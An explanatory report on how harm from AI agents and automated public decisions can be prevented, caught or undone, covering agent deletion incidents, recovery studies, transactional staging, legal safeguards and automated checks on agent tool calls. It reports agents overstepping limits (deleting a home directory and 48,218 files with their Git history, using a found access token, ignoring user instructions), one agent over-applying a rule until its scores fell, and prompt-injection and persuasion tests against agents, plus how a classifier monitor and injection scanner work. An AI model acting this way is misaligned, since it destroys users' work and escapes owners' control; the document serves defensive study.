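Recovery from other deletions in 2026 also depended on where the copies were. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked an agent for a script to clean up temporary files. The agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds all of a user's work. The script passed, but the test's own cleanup step used the same variable name and deleted the home directory. Guillemot had no daily backup but recovered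 most of the data from version-control records, session logs and other traces.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a worse case, in which an agent clearing out a test environment followed 614 shortcuts into a developer's real working files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The agent also destroyed the stored versions in Git, the system programmers use to keep old copies of their files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents.

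### What users report when they try to recover

Famous incidents can't show how often recovery works. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, the broadest study of the question so far, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public evidence about recovery in 50 agent systems up to 9 November 2026. Twelve were research prototypes. The other 38 were products and open-source projects that people use, mostly coding-agent "harnesses", the software that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls.

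Hapuarachchi looked for eight kinds of recovery mechanism in each system and graded the evidence for each, from no trace to an identifiable person describing its use in a real run. The 38 systems in practical use had 128 of these real-use reports. The run fully recovered in 19, partly recovered in 54, and failed to recover in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

| Mechanism | Real-use reports | Full recoveries |
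|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs used to diagnose and repair | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and validation steps together | 39 | 3 |
| Compensating actions in outside systems | 0 | 0 |

Several of these are not corrective controls. Human approval is usually preventive, and a sandbox limits what an agent can reach by isolating it. Resuming a crashed run saves the user's work but may have nothing to do with harm. The evidence on undoing wrong actions comes mainly from the rollback reports, and there are only 15 of them.

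The stories behind them are still useful because they show how an undo function can work as designed and leave the user worse off. A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. In another tool, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of the helper agents it had started. A rollback needs to undo everything the agent changed and nothing that anyone else changed, and neither tool did this. Logs look better in the table because they only show what happened, and a person then makes the repairs by hand. None of the 25 reports about logs described an outright failure.

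Rollback may work far more often than one time in 15. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and post "issues", which are mostly complaints about bugs. People seldom open an issue to say that a rollback worked. If 9,900 of 10,000 rollbacks succeeded, and users reported 14 of the 100 failures but only one of the successes, the public record would show one success in 15, although the true success rate would be 99%.

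The counting method makes the figures even less like a failure rate. The study counts one outcome for each combination of system and mechanism, 128 in all, so a tool with a million successful undos counts as much as one that somebody tried once. AI models did the initial coding, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label, but no second person checked them independently. Hapuarachchi says that the counts describe the public record and are not failure rates. A log of every attempted recovery from the companies that run these tools would show the actual failure rate, but the projects in the study seldom published their own measurements.

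*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a rollback would have helped in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them attempting research questions. An AI model read the complete record of each run and identified where the error entered and which controls could have reached it. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

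In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only about one in eight of those cases. An agent or a tool raised an alarm in 31% of runs, yet no response removed the error. However, Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed, so their sample excluded any run in which an agent noticed its mistake, fixed it and finished the task.

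The finding about plans matters more for the choice between prevention and correction. Rollback alone returns an agent to the moment before it went wrong, with the same instructions and the same misunderstanding. If the online shop's agent has misread the refund policy, restoring yesterday's records and restarting it will produce the same wrong refunds unless someone first corrects the misreading.

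In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering when it is wrong.

### Holding the changes until someone has checked them

Databases have long had a cleaner way to undo changes. They group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either as a whole or not at all. If a bank's computer fails after taking $100 from one account but before adding it to another, the database discards the half-finished transfer. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that treats an AI agent's whole task similarly.

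Suppose the shop asks an agent to correct a set of product files, delete the old versions and email a summary to a supplier. With Cordon the task would go like this:

1. Cordon catches each tool call before it runs and attaches it to the task.
2. It makes the edits and deletions in a shadow copy of the files. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, but everyone else still sees the originals.
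3. It puts the email in an outbox and doesn't send it.
4. Throughout the task, it keeps a record of which results fed into which later steps. If the agent took part of its summary from a file of customers' addresses, the record connects that file to the email.
5. It checks the collected changes together, against what the user asked for, what the agent has permission to do and what the shop's policy allows.
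6. If they pass, it commits them, which means replacing the real files with the shadow copy and releasing the email. If they fail, it throws the shadow copy away and cancels the email.

Chen and colleagues write the rule for committing a transaction T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at that moment. E stands for the actions that reach the outside world, and W and D stand for the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the whole task is valid, every outside action is still pending, and every local change can still be reversed.

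Checking the task as a whole catches harmful combinations of steps that each look harmless. Reading a customer file and emailing a supplier are both routine, but emailing the supplier information from that file may not be. The researchers tried 45 multi-step tasks that each contained a risk of broadly this kind. An agent without protection carried out the harmful step in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, noticed 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle risks that nobody had planned for.

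Its rollback test used five scripted botched tasks, each run three times, and checked whether work could continue after the undo. Cordon removed every trace of the botched step in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and work could continue in all 15 runs. Git's ordinary restore command left behind a median of 73 differences, because it ignores untracked files, and work could not continue in any of the runs. A more thorough combination of Git commands succeeded in 12. It failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git did not restore.

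Cordon slowed agents moderately. On the 45 risky tasks, the average time, including the wait for approval, rose from about 26 seconds to 31 when a person approved every request. Agents using Cordon did about as well as unprotected ones on two standard sets of harmless tasks.

Cordon's rollback is mostly prevention, if prevention means stopping an action before it takes effect. An edit in a shadow copy hasn't taken effect, so nobody has read the edited file, relied on it or built on it, and discarding the edit takes milliseconds. Cordon doesn't undo tasks it has already committed. If the shop finds a wrong price a week later, it needs an ordinary backup and somebody to work out which later changes to keep.

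Cordon can also reverse only what it can see and control. Until an email is released, it is an entry in Cordon's outbox. After that, the supplier's mail server has a copy and someone may have read it, and the shop cannot undo either. A payment is similar, since the money is then in an account at another bank, under that bank's rules. The request that deleted PocketOS's database went to Railway's servers, so a system like Cordon might have held it back but could not have undone it.

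In some tasks, the agent can't leave its outside actions until the end. If it has to negotiate a delivery date with the supplier, it must send its first email before the task is finished, because it needs the reply. It then has to send each message separately, and it can't take back any it has sent. The more an agent's work involves dealing with other people, the less of it fits in a single transaction.

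### Offsetting what cannot be erased

A sent message or a completed payment can only be offset by a later step, called a compensating action. Software engineers have a standard pattern for this called a saga. They divide a long job into steps and pair each step with one that offsets it, such as "charge the card" with "refund the card", or "book the courier" with "cancel the courier". If the fourth step fails, the software runs the offsetting steps for the third, second and first.

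None of the 38 tools in practical use that Hapuarachchi examined offers a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Two can clean up after themselves when one of their own setup steps fails, which is a much more limited ability. Three of the 12 research prototypes had tested compensation, but only on benchmarks. Existing products mostly try to prevent such effects by asking for approval or isolating the agent, and they offer undo functions for local files.

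Compensation is harder for an AI agent than for ordinary software, partly because of the agent's memory. Suppose the shop's agent pays a $60 refund and then crashes. The shop restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent has no memory of paying, so it pays the refund again. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that agents in current checkpoint systems can repeat payments this way.

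Payment software normally prevents repeats by giving each request a unique key and ignoring a second request with the same key. But an agent writes its request anew each time. If the second version has different wording or a slightly different amount, a key calculated from its contents will also be different, and the second payment will go through. It is safer for the software around the agent to assign the key based on the order, not the agent's text, and to store it where a rollback won't affect it. Chen and colleagues are similarly cautious with their outbox. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

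Even when a compensating action works, it may offset only part of the loss. Say the agent wrongly charges a customer $400 and the shop refunds it three days later. In the meantime, the customer's rent payment bounced and the bank charged a $35 fee. The shop's records show the $400 charge but not the fee. To repair the whole loss, the shop has to ask the customer what else happened and be ready to believe the answer. The Dutch government had roughly the same problem with 70,000 applicants.

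### The corrections nobody remembers

All of this evidence tends to make harm look harder to undo than it is. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, founders write angry posts while their data is missing, and programmers report undo buttons that don't work, but an error that somebody quickly reverses leaves almost nothing for a researcher to find. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* recalls that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in 2025. People still talk about the deletion, but the article adds that Replit's chief executive later said the data had been restored.

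One well-documented case of prompt correction followed the brief US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, share prices plunged and rebounded within about half an hour, in a market dominated by automated trading. As buyers and sellers withdrew, the exchanges' computers matched some orders with placeholder quotes, which were set at prices so extreme that nobody had expected to trade at them. Shares in some large companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. The two federal market regulators later counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body agreed to cancel all of these trades.

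They could do this quickly because exchange rules already allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, and their records identified both sides of every trade, so no one had to come forward and complain. Share trades also took three business days to settle at that time, so the money and the shares had not yet moved. This delay worked much like the shop's one-hour hold on refunds.

Robodebt also had the records, but it had no such hold and no standing rule for cancelling debts. The government was collecting the money and would also have had to admit the error. The exchanges had less to lose because the trades they cancelled were between other people.

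The cancellations could hurt buyers, and they didn't help every seller. Someone who had bought shares at a few cents and already resold them at a normal price could have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and so owe shares they no longer had. A seller whose trade was 59% below the earlier price got nothing back.

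## What checks come before an automated decision about a person?

The stock exchanges could cancel thousands of bad trades partly because the money had not yet moved. A public body that decides to stop someone's benefit also has time to correct a mistake before the payments end, and it has several earlier chances to catch one.

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 10,000 households and reviews every claim once a year. The city wants a system that compares each claim with tax and employment records and either continues or stops the payments.

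### Legal authority

Before anyone writes the software, the city's lawyers should compare each rule it will apply with housing benefit law. Robodebt failed at this step, and testing its arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. One careful reading of the rules protects all 10,000 households, so this is probably the city's cheapest check.

The lawyers also need to establish whether the law allows a computer to make this decision alone. Even if it does, Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether AI suits the task before asking how to use it.

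### Impact assessments and audits

An impact assessment is a written study, done before launch, of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Canada's federal government requires its departments to do one for their automated decisions. The department fills in a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels, which determines the later checks it gets. The levels range from I, for decisions with brief, reversible effects, to IV, for decisions with permanent effects. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

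The obvious weakness is that the organisation usually assesses itself. Risk and compliance staff told Caetano and colleagues that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk wherever they have discretion. An organisation may also not realise that it has anything to assess. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to about 30 employers about automated recruitment. Its main finding, quoted by the legal directory Chambers, was that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers adds that employers did not realise this. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the ICO also found serious deficiencies in the employers' risk assessments. The group was too small to show how common these problems are.

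Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Enforcement was weak. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

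These figures measure whether employers published documents, not whether audits led to fewer unfair rejections. Good evidence on outcomes is missing for impact assessments as well. In the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of its own new guidance, the regulator expects less harm to people, but bases this on reasoning about how organisations will respond, not on a measured reduction.

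### Testing on past cases

The city can run the system on last year's claims and compare its decisions with the correct ones. It should count wrongful stops, which hurt families, separately from wrongful continuations, which cost the city money. It should also count both errors for each group that might fare worse, such as disabled people, migrants or people with irregular work.

Past cases can be misleading because organisations learn the truth about only some of them. A bank trains its lending model on whether past borrowers repaid, but it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Similarly, if the city's inspectors investigated only households they suspected, the city's records contain few confirmed errors among other households.

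In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticised a draft of the EU's AI Act for requiring data to be "free of errors and complete". They argued that this was statistically unrealistic, and that even perfect data becomes outdated as society changes. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

Amsterdam tested more thoroughly than most. In 2025 MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on Smart Check, the city's system for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. On past cases, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on live applications and found a fault that the tests on past cases had missed. The system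 now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, and the city dropped it.

### Running in parallel

Parallel running is a safer kind of live trial. The new system receives real cases and records what it would have decided, but staff still make the actual decisions, without seeing the system's answers. Somebody then examines the cases where the two disagree. A sample of the cases where they agree is worth examining too, since staff and the system may misread the rules in the same way.

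Like the shop's audit of refunds, the trial has to be large enough. Finding no errors in 300 random cases is fairly good evidence that the overall error rate is below 1%, but much weaker evidence about small groups. If a fifth of claimants have irregular work, the sample will include only about 60 of them. A system that gets 4% of their cases wrong would still have about a 9% chance (0.96⁶⁰) of getting all 60 right. The city should therefore sample each group separately.

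### Checking the facts of the case

Once the system is live, it needs to check each household's data before acting on it. The software can test whether the records belong to the right person, cover the right months, contain plausible values and agree with one another. If someone has typed a yearly income into the field for monthly income, the household will seem to earn 12 times what it does, and a simple upper limit on income will catch the error.

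The city also has to decide what happens when a check fails. If the tax office and the claimant give different incomes, the system should refer the case to a person, not pick the higher figure. The check will still miss plausible errors, such as using the income of a neighbour with the same name and similar pay.

### Referring uncertain cases to staff

Many systems can estimate the probability that each answer is right, called its confidence. The city sets a threshold, say 90%. The system decides cases at or above the threshold and refers the rest to staff.

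Suppose the system is on average 99% confident in 6,000 of the 10,000 cases, 95% confident in 2,000, 85% in 1,000 and 65% in the last 1,000. Suppose also that it is well calibrated, so that, for example, answers with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. If it decided every case, it would make 60, 100, 150 and 350 mistakes in these four groups, or 660 altogether. Staff spend half an hour on each case referred to them and get 1 in 10 wrong.

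| Threshold | Cases the system decides | Its mistakes | Cases for staff | Staff hours | All mistakes, including staff's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 660 (6.6%) | 0 | 0 | 660 |
| 75% | 9,000 | 310 (3.4%) | 1,000 | 500 | 410 |
| 90% | 8,000 | 160 (2.0%) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 360 |
| 97% | 6,000 | 60 (1.0%) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 460 |

Raising the threshold always reduces the system's mistakes and gives staff more work. But the total number of mistakes rises again at a threshold of 97%, because staff are now handling 2,000 cases that the system would get right 95% of the time and they get right only 90% of the time. A city that looked only at the system's error rate would think this was an improvement. The best threshold therefore depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are.

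The best threshold also depends on the harm. Let c be the system's confidence, L the cost of a wrong decision, e the share of cases that staff get wrong and k the cost of a review. Referral is worthwhile when

(1 − c)L > eL + k,

which is the same as c < 1 − e − k/L. Say a review costs €20. If a wrongful stop does €5,000 of harm, the threshold for stopping payments should be about 90%. If a wrongful continuation costs €200, the threshold for continuing them should be 80%. It makes sense, then, to demand more confidence before the system takes something away. But with staff who get 10% of cases wrong, no amount of harm justifies a threshold above 90%. Beyond that the city needs better reviewers, not more reviews.

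All of this relies on the confidence figures being right. If the city changes how it counts overtime pay and nobody updates the system, it might still report 99% confidence in the same 6,000 cases but get 6% of them wrong. That would be 360 mistakes instead of the expected 60, and staff would see none of them because 99% is above the threshold for review. Raising that threshold from 90% to 97% would double the staff's hours without catching any of the 360. Rechecking a random 300 of the 6,000 cases would reveal the problem, since reviewers should find about 18 errors instead of 3.

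A system's confidence can also match its accuracy overall but not for a particular group. Suppose 2,000 of the claimants have irregular work and 8,000 have steady jobs. At the 90% threshold, the system decides 1,000 cases from the first group and 7,000 from the second, with an average confidence of 98% in both. It makes 160 mistakes in total, the 2% that its confidence implies. But 100 of them affect people with irregular work, whose error rate is 10%, compared with less than 1% for people with steady jobs. Half of those with irregular work also have to wait for staff to review their case, compared with one in eight of the others.

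In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues applied confidence thresholds to models on five benchmark sets of images and texts. Referring more cases raised average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups, and for some groups the accuracy of the remaining decisions fell. A model that has learned a misleading shortcut can be most confident in the cases where the shortcut fails. The researchers measured accuracy, not harm, and their data did not include decisions on benefits or loans.

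### Notice before the payments stop

The last check is to tell the family before the decision takes effect. A useful letter gives that date, the income figure the system used and an easy way to dispute it. The city keeps paying while it looks into any reply. The family may see within seconds that the income belongs to somebody else, an error that checking whether the figure is plausible would not catch.

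Notifying people before a decision doesn't protect them if they don't see the notice. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer opened, and a claimant who didn't answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong.

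Giving notice also costs money. Suppose the city sends 500 letters, 30 of them mistaken, and pays €300 per household during a two-week notice period. It will pay about €141,000 to the 470 households that aren't entitled to it. That comes to €4,700 for each wrongful stop it prevents if all 30 families reply, and twice as much if only half do. The city may recover some of the money later.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients must have a chance to be heard before their payments stop, because people who are wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it ruled that disability benefits could stop without a full hearing first. The court considered how much the person could lose, how far another safeguard would reduce errors, and what that safeguard would cost the government. It noted that disability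 benefits did not depend on financial need, and that people who won later would receive the payments they had missed.

### What European and British law requires

The most important rules here are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's version of it as amended by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the EU's AI Act. This section describes them as they stand in December 2026.

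| Rules | Before the decision | After the decision | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | No solely automated significant decisions, with three exceptions; an impact assessment | Human review; a chance to comment; a right to contest | Yes |
| UK GDPR | Restrictions mainly where the decision uses sensitive data; an impact assessment | Information about the decision; human review; a chance to comment; a right to contest | Yes, in this form since February 2026 |
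| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" systems | Risk management, data quality and human oversight | Monitoring; reports of serious incidents | Main duties from December 2027 |

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as a decision covered by Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on it, so a lender can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal. Article 22 is still a rather indirect preventive control, because it restricts who or what may decide without testing whether the decision is correct.

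The EU may loosen the right in Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let companies automate decisions for contracts even where a person could have made them. The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the ban in principle, and a compromise described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, would also keep it. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament must wait until it has a position too, so Article 22 still applies.

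The AI Act regulates in more detail how an organisation builds and runs a system. It classes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must identify risks and test for them before launch, and design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. Public bodies that use one must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems like the city's, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, already apply.

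The duties to monitor a system in use and report serious incidents probably won't bind the city's supplier before December 2027 either. They are in a separate chapter of the AI Act, outside the sections that Cuatrecasas lists as postponed, but they apply to high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections defines "high-risk". But the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act, already requires an impact assessment before an organisation makes extensive use of automated evaluations to take significant decisions about people.

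### From restriction to challenge in the UK

Until this year the UK had the same Article 22 as the EU. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* dates the new rules to 5 February 2026. They generally allow an organisation to make significant decisions by computer alone if it gives people information about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

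Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. If the city were in Britain and its system used information about disabilities, it would need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis. Organisations also can't make solely automated decisions when they process data under "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that covers purposes such as preventing crime. A system that used only income and rent data would face neither restriction.

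The change makes quick decisions easier, which helps someone who needs a loan or a benefit today. It also leaves more of the work of preventing lasting harm to the person affected, who has to understand the decision and object to it. The ICO tries to make that easier in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). An organisation should explain which factors led to the particular decision, not just repeat its privacy notice, and the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome. Random spot checks don't satisfy the right to human intervention, because the person has to be able to ask for it. The ICO also wants organisations to track how often reviewers overturn decisions, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. This guidance is still a draft, and in November the ICO still described its work on automated decisions as forthcoming.

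These safeguards apply only to "solely" automated decisions, which the new Act defines as those with no meaningful human involvement. In the ICO's impact assessment, 84% of British organisations that use AI report checking its output and 67% report significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the recruitment review shows that employers can be badly wrong about their own processes.

The Act lets the police withhold the four safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if the suspect hasn't complained. A benefit claimant gets no such automatic review under the new rules. The ICO's draft gives organisations up to a month to act on a challenge, and two more months if it is complex. None of the four safeguards requires the city to keep paying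 in the meantime, so a family could miss three months' rent before anyone corrects the mistake.

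## How do automated checks on an AI agent's actions work?

A family can read a letter and dispute the decision before their benefit stops. But an AI agent may run hundreds of commands during a single task, too many for people to review one by one, so software has to do most of the checking. This is possible because the agent's harness, not its model, carries out the tool calls, and the harness can hold each call until a pre-action check returns a result.

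Checks differ mainly in how much information they use. The simplest ones compare the tool call with a list of rules. Others also look up the file or record the call refers to, read what the user asked for, or try the action on a copy and observe the result.

### Written instructions and enforced barriers

Many teams rely on an even simpler method, a file of rules that the agent reads before it starts work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared such a file with an enforced barrier. Three coding agents did small programming jobs, each of which tempted them to use a forbidden route after being refused on the permitted one, take a destructive shortcut, obey an instruction planted in material they had to read, or add a suspicious software package. For the first three temptations, a filter with no AI in it, placed between the agent and the service it was using, could block and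 record any forbidden request.

With the filter in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and in 2 of 45 runs with it. OpenCode running a DeepSeek model made all of these attempts, and the filter stopped every one. In another 45 runs with a neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 runs, and the service itself refused them in 3 of those 7.

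Dhuri concludes that a rules file only informs an agent of its owner's wishes and that a gate is what limits the agent's access. The experiment supports the claim about the gate better than the claim about the file. The plan included runs without the filter, both with and without the rules file, but an error in the launch script kept the filter on for both groups. The study therefore can't show how often the file alone would have kept an agent from crossing a boundary. Each temptation also had only 15 runs per group, far too few to draw conclusions from a difference of 3 attempts versus 2. One result suggests that the file helped. Without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the file, no such token reached the service in five runs, although the filter blocked one attempt.

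Written rules can also make agents perform worse. One rule in the file required agents to demand a unique key with any request that someone might send twice, such as a payment. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, applied the rule to functions where the task hadn't specified a key, and its average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents that did those tasks changed by less than 2.5 points.

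There is better evidence that agents sometimes disregard instructions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model had not followed an instruction from the user. In 28 reports, the harness had shortened a long session to make room, which removed the instruction from the text the model was working from. These reports can't show how often agents follow instructions, because people don't file reports when they do. But an instruction is a poor defence against serious harm if it can be lost partway through a job.

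### Fixed rules

The filter in that experiment worked because Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) applies the same idea more generally in a system called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed digital record of one agent's permissions and their limits. A separate "policy pack" contains the rules for each kind of action.

Suppose the online shop's passport lets its agent pay refunds of up to $200, and the agent misreads a message and requests a refund of $900. The check would go like this:

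1. The harness holds the tool call and passes it to the checker.
2. The checker confirms that the passport is active. If the shop has suspended the agent, the answer is no.
3. It looks for refunds in the passport's list of permitted actions, and denies anything that isn't there.
4. It finds the policy pack for refunds. If there isn't one, it denies the request.
5. It confirms that the passport has the level of identity verification that refunds require.
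6. It tests the request against each rule in the pack. One rule denies any amount above the passport's limit. Since $900 is more than $200, the checker denies the refund.
7. It signs a record of the decision and returns the reason, which the agent can pass on to the customer.

A request for $150 would have gone on to the rules about currency and reason codes and, if it passed, to the payment software. The check uses no AI model, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. In 1,000 trials, the online version took a median of 53 milliseconds. The design can also refer an action to a person, but the published software did not yet include that option. A shop that wants a manager to approve every refund over $200 would have to build that step itself.

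Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, tested the system with a public game in which players try to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it shouldn't. At the easiest level, the passport permitted almost any transfer, and 74.6% of attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, which had a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

The contrast is good evidence that persuading the model achieves nothing when software outside the model has the final decision, but weak evidence of how well rules distinguish proper transfers from improper ones. The passport at the hardest level listed no permitted actions and set a limit of $0, so the checker would have refused every proper transfer as well as every attack. Players also chose which levels to attempt, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops and runs the software. A more useful test would mix proper and improper transfers and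 count both the proper ones refused and the improper ones allowed.

Fixed rules can't detect harmful actions that stay within the agent's permitted limits. The example refund pack requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, but not an order number. A $90 refund to the wrong customer would pass, and so would a second refund on the same order. The agent supplies the reason code, so if it has misread the refund policy, it will probably still supply an acceptable one. The rules can only compare values in the request with values in the passport, so to stop refunds from exceeding the price of the order, the harness would first have to look up the price and add it to the request.

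The checker also evaluates each call separately, so several refunds that are each under the limit can add up to a total the shop would not have approved. Uchibeke acknowledges this, and a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

Approvals can go out of date as well. Suppose the checker approves a $90 refund, but a member of staff refunds the same order by hand before the money leaves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose tying each approval to one exact, final action, letting the software use it only once, and rechecking the conditions at that moment. In each of 100 trials of a small prototype from their security company, 32 processes tried to use one approval at the same time and exactly one succeeded. Single use would prevent two refunds from one approval, but the agent could still request a second approval and refund the order again unless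 the conditions required that nobody had already refunded it.

### Checking that an action is valid

A validity check looks up whatever the action refers to and confirms that the software can carry out the action as written. For example, it can find out whether order 4417 exists and who placed it, which a limit on amounts can't do.

Althoubi built an automated check for shell commands, the typed instructions that programmers and coding agents use to control a computer. It has three parts. The first uses the computer's own command reader to test whether a command is well formed, without running it. The second checks that the program named in the command is installed. The third compares the command's options with those in the program's help text.

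The test used 1,986 valid commands from a public collection and four times as many invalid ones, made by breaking valid commands in various ways. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and blocked 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two parts caught half of the errors and blocked no valid commands. The third wrongly blocked 198 because it rejected genuine options that it had failed to find in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests that the first two parts should block commands and the third should only warn.

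A false-block rate of 10% would be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, because four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, while most of a competent agent's commands are valid. If an agent ran 1,000 commands and 20 were invalid, the check would catch about 19 of those but also block 98 valid commands. About five of every six blocks would therefore be mistakes. An adjusted version reduced the false-block rate to 7.0% by ignoring one ambiguous type of option. It caught as many errors as before, but this was to be expected because the test contained no errors of that type.

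In the tests on program files, edits placed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace were never silently misplaced. But when the file had changed in the meantime, only 17.6% of the quoted edits were applied, and the rest failed with an error message.

Accepting near matches raised the success rate to 97.7% but put the other 2.3% of edits in the wrong place. Among edits in several parts, 39% went in the wrong place. A stricter version accepted a near match only if it was very close and clearly better than the next best. It misplaced 1 edit in 8,320 but applied only about half of the single edits to changed files.

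If an agent asks a shop's software to refund "the third order in the list", the refund will go to the wrong person if a new order arrives and moves the others down. If the request must give the order number, the customer's name and the item, the software can compare all three with its records and refuse the refund if they don't match.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the errors were artificial. Althoubi tested only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real AI model, and all were valid, so 95.8% is not an estimate of the share of a real agent's errors the check would catch.

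### A second model as the judge

An action can satisfy every rule and refer to real records but still be something nobody asked for. To catch that, a check has to compare the action with the user's request, which usually requires another AI model. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs this kind of check instead of asking the user to approve each command. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards.

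Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how one coding agent's actions are checked. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions about what to block. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only on the actions the first has flagged, and reasons through each one before deciding.

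The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate scanner checks the results for such instructions and warns the agent about any it finds.

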